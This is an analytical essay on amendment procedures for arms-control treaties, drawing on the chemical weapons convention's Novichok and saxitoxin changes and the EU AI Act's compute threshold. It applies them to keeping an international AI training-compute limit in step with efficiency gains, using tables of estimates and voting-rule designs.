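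A government sends its proposed change to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. If a party objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session, by two thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after notification.

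In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet scientists had developed these agents in secret, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not include them. On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to the lists. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, but that one party objected.

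Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, had meanwhile proposed its own additions. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes consultations among the four governments, after which Russia revised its list. According to McLeish, Russia dropped one of its five groups of chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia initially objected to the Western proposal but changed its position after other states accepted its alternative.

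So Russia's objection gained it time and a hearing for its own proposal, but not a veto. The threat of a vote was real. Two days later, the same conference adopted its budget by 106 votes to 19, over Russia's opposition.

An earlier change fixed a rule that worked badly. The convention required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a chemical on its strictest list to another country. The list included saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, and food inspectors needed tiny amounts of it to calibrate their tests. Under the rule, deliveries that had taken days could take six to eight weeks, according to OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk and proposing that the rule be relaxed for quantities under 5 milligrams.

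Members then exempted medical and diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams from the 30-day wait. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to OPCW (2000), although the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade lists March 2000. Governments had negotiated the convention for more than a decade, so even slow drafting can miss problems. A 30-day notice rule for AI training runs could easily cover something harmless too.

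The obvious way to abuse the procedure for technical changes is to present a political change as a technical one. The drafters partly prevented this by excluding the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. Changing those rules still requires an amendment that no member votes against.

### A training limit that loosens by itself

An AI treaty would need such a procedure because a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer can do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ when governments signed. This larger figure is the effective computation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the effective computation after two years is 36 times the limit.

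Nobody knows well how fast the computation needed for a given AI result is falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale to compare models from different years, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate as about sixfold. Their more direct checks, which they considered unreliable, ranged from 2 to 400 times. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

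| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective computation after two years | Limit that would keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, central | 2.7× | 7× | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Tadepalli, 95% interval | 1.8× to 6.3× | 3× to 40× | 3.1 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²² |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 4× to 36× | 2.5 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²² |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10²² |
| *The Closing Window* | 3× to 60× | 9× to 3,600× | 1.1 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

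The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs. These average 2.7-fold and 1.35-fold a year, respectively. The paper also attributes 72 percent of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change in the design of language models. If progress comes in jumps like this, lowering the limit by the same factor every year will be too strict in some years and too lax in others.

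Lowering the limit also means watching more computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of hardware, or a large amount from the start. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computation would stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

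How fast governments can respond depends on where drafters put the number. The times below for the articles and the technical body are assumptions, and the time for the annex is how long the Novichok change took.

| Place of the limit | Time to change it | Loosening meanwhile at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the treaty | 5 years | 243× | 7,776× |
| Annex | 20 months | 6× | 20× |
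| Technical body | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.6× |

A technical body is by far the fastest way to correct the text, but its decisions would not be purely technical. If its experts assume threefold progress a year, they will cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations after two years. If they assume sixfold progress, they will cut it to 2.8 × 10²². A company that needs 5 × 10²² operations for its next model could go ahead under the first limit but not the second, so it would have a strong interest in who sits on the body and which estimate they use.

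### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵

Negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission settled the AI Act, a domestic EU law, in closed talks from 6 to 8 December 2023. The first session lasted about 22 hours. None of the three had included a compute threshold in its original position, but the final text presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

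Officials spent the following weeks turning the political deal into a complete text, which most people first saw when it leaked in January 2024. Parliament approved it in March and adopted a long corrigendum in April to correct the text's numbering and language.

The negotiators did not have to get the threshold exactly right. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware. Parliament or the member states then have three months to block the change, and can extend that period by another three.

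It is unclear whether the computation threshold should be raised or lowered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs probably exceed 10²⁶ operations. More models therefore cross the threshold, and companies can argue for raising it so that the duties apply only to the leading models. But there is also an argument for lowering it, because three years of threefold annual efficiency gains would let a developer match a 10²⁵-operation model from December 2023 with about 4 × 10²³ operations.

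The Commission answers to Parliament, the member states and the EU's courts. An international technical body would probably have much weaker supervision, so the EU's arrangement is a better model for the procedure than for the amount of power to delegate.

### Does easy amendment weaken the bargain?

A government may refuse to make lasting sacrifices for a rule that others can change. If a state destroys chips in return for a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and a majority later raises the limit to 10²⁶, it cannot get the chips back. It might therefore demand compensation in advance or decide not to join. Parliaments have a related objection, since they would be approving a treaty without knowing its future terms. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to treat some decisions of the Montreal Protocol's parties as enforceable American law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional problems.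 Those decisions concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not adjustments.

Letting objectors opt out is a poor solution. Members of the whaling convention can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects in time is not bound. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and resumed hunting in 1993. If the largest AI developer could do the same, the others would be restricting only themselves.

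A fixed limit on computation does not preserve the original bargain, because training methods improve every year and allow more capable models within the same limit, without the parties voting for the change. This favours whoever wants to train larger models. Making the treaty hard to amend would protect that advantage, and the strongest state could still threaten to withdraw if it disliked the result.

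Separate majorities would prevent one powerful state from rewriting the terms alone. Suppose a treaty has 42 members, two of which have leading AI developers, and a change needs two thirds of all members plus a majority of both the leading states and the rest. Both leading states must then agree, along with at least 26 of the other 40. Drafters could also let the technical body change only the number, within a set range, and require an ordinary amendment for changes to inspections and voting rights.

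But each leading state could then block a reduction while the limit loosened in its favour. Drafters could reverse the default by making the limit fall by a factor of three each year unless the same majorities vote to stop it. A state that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the others. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.35 a year, the limit would be about five times too strict after two years, and either leading state could block the correction.
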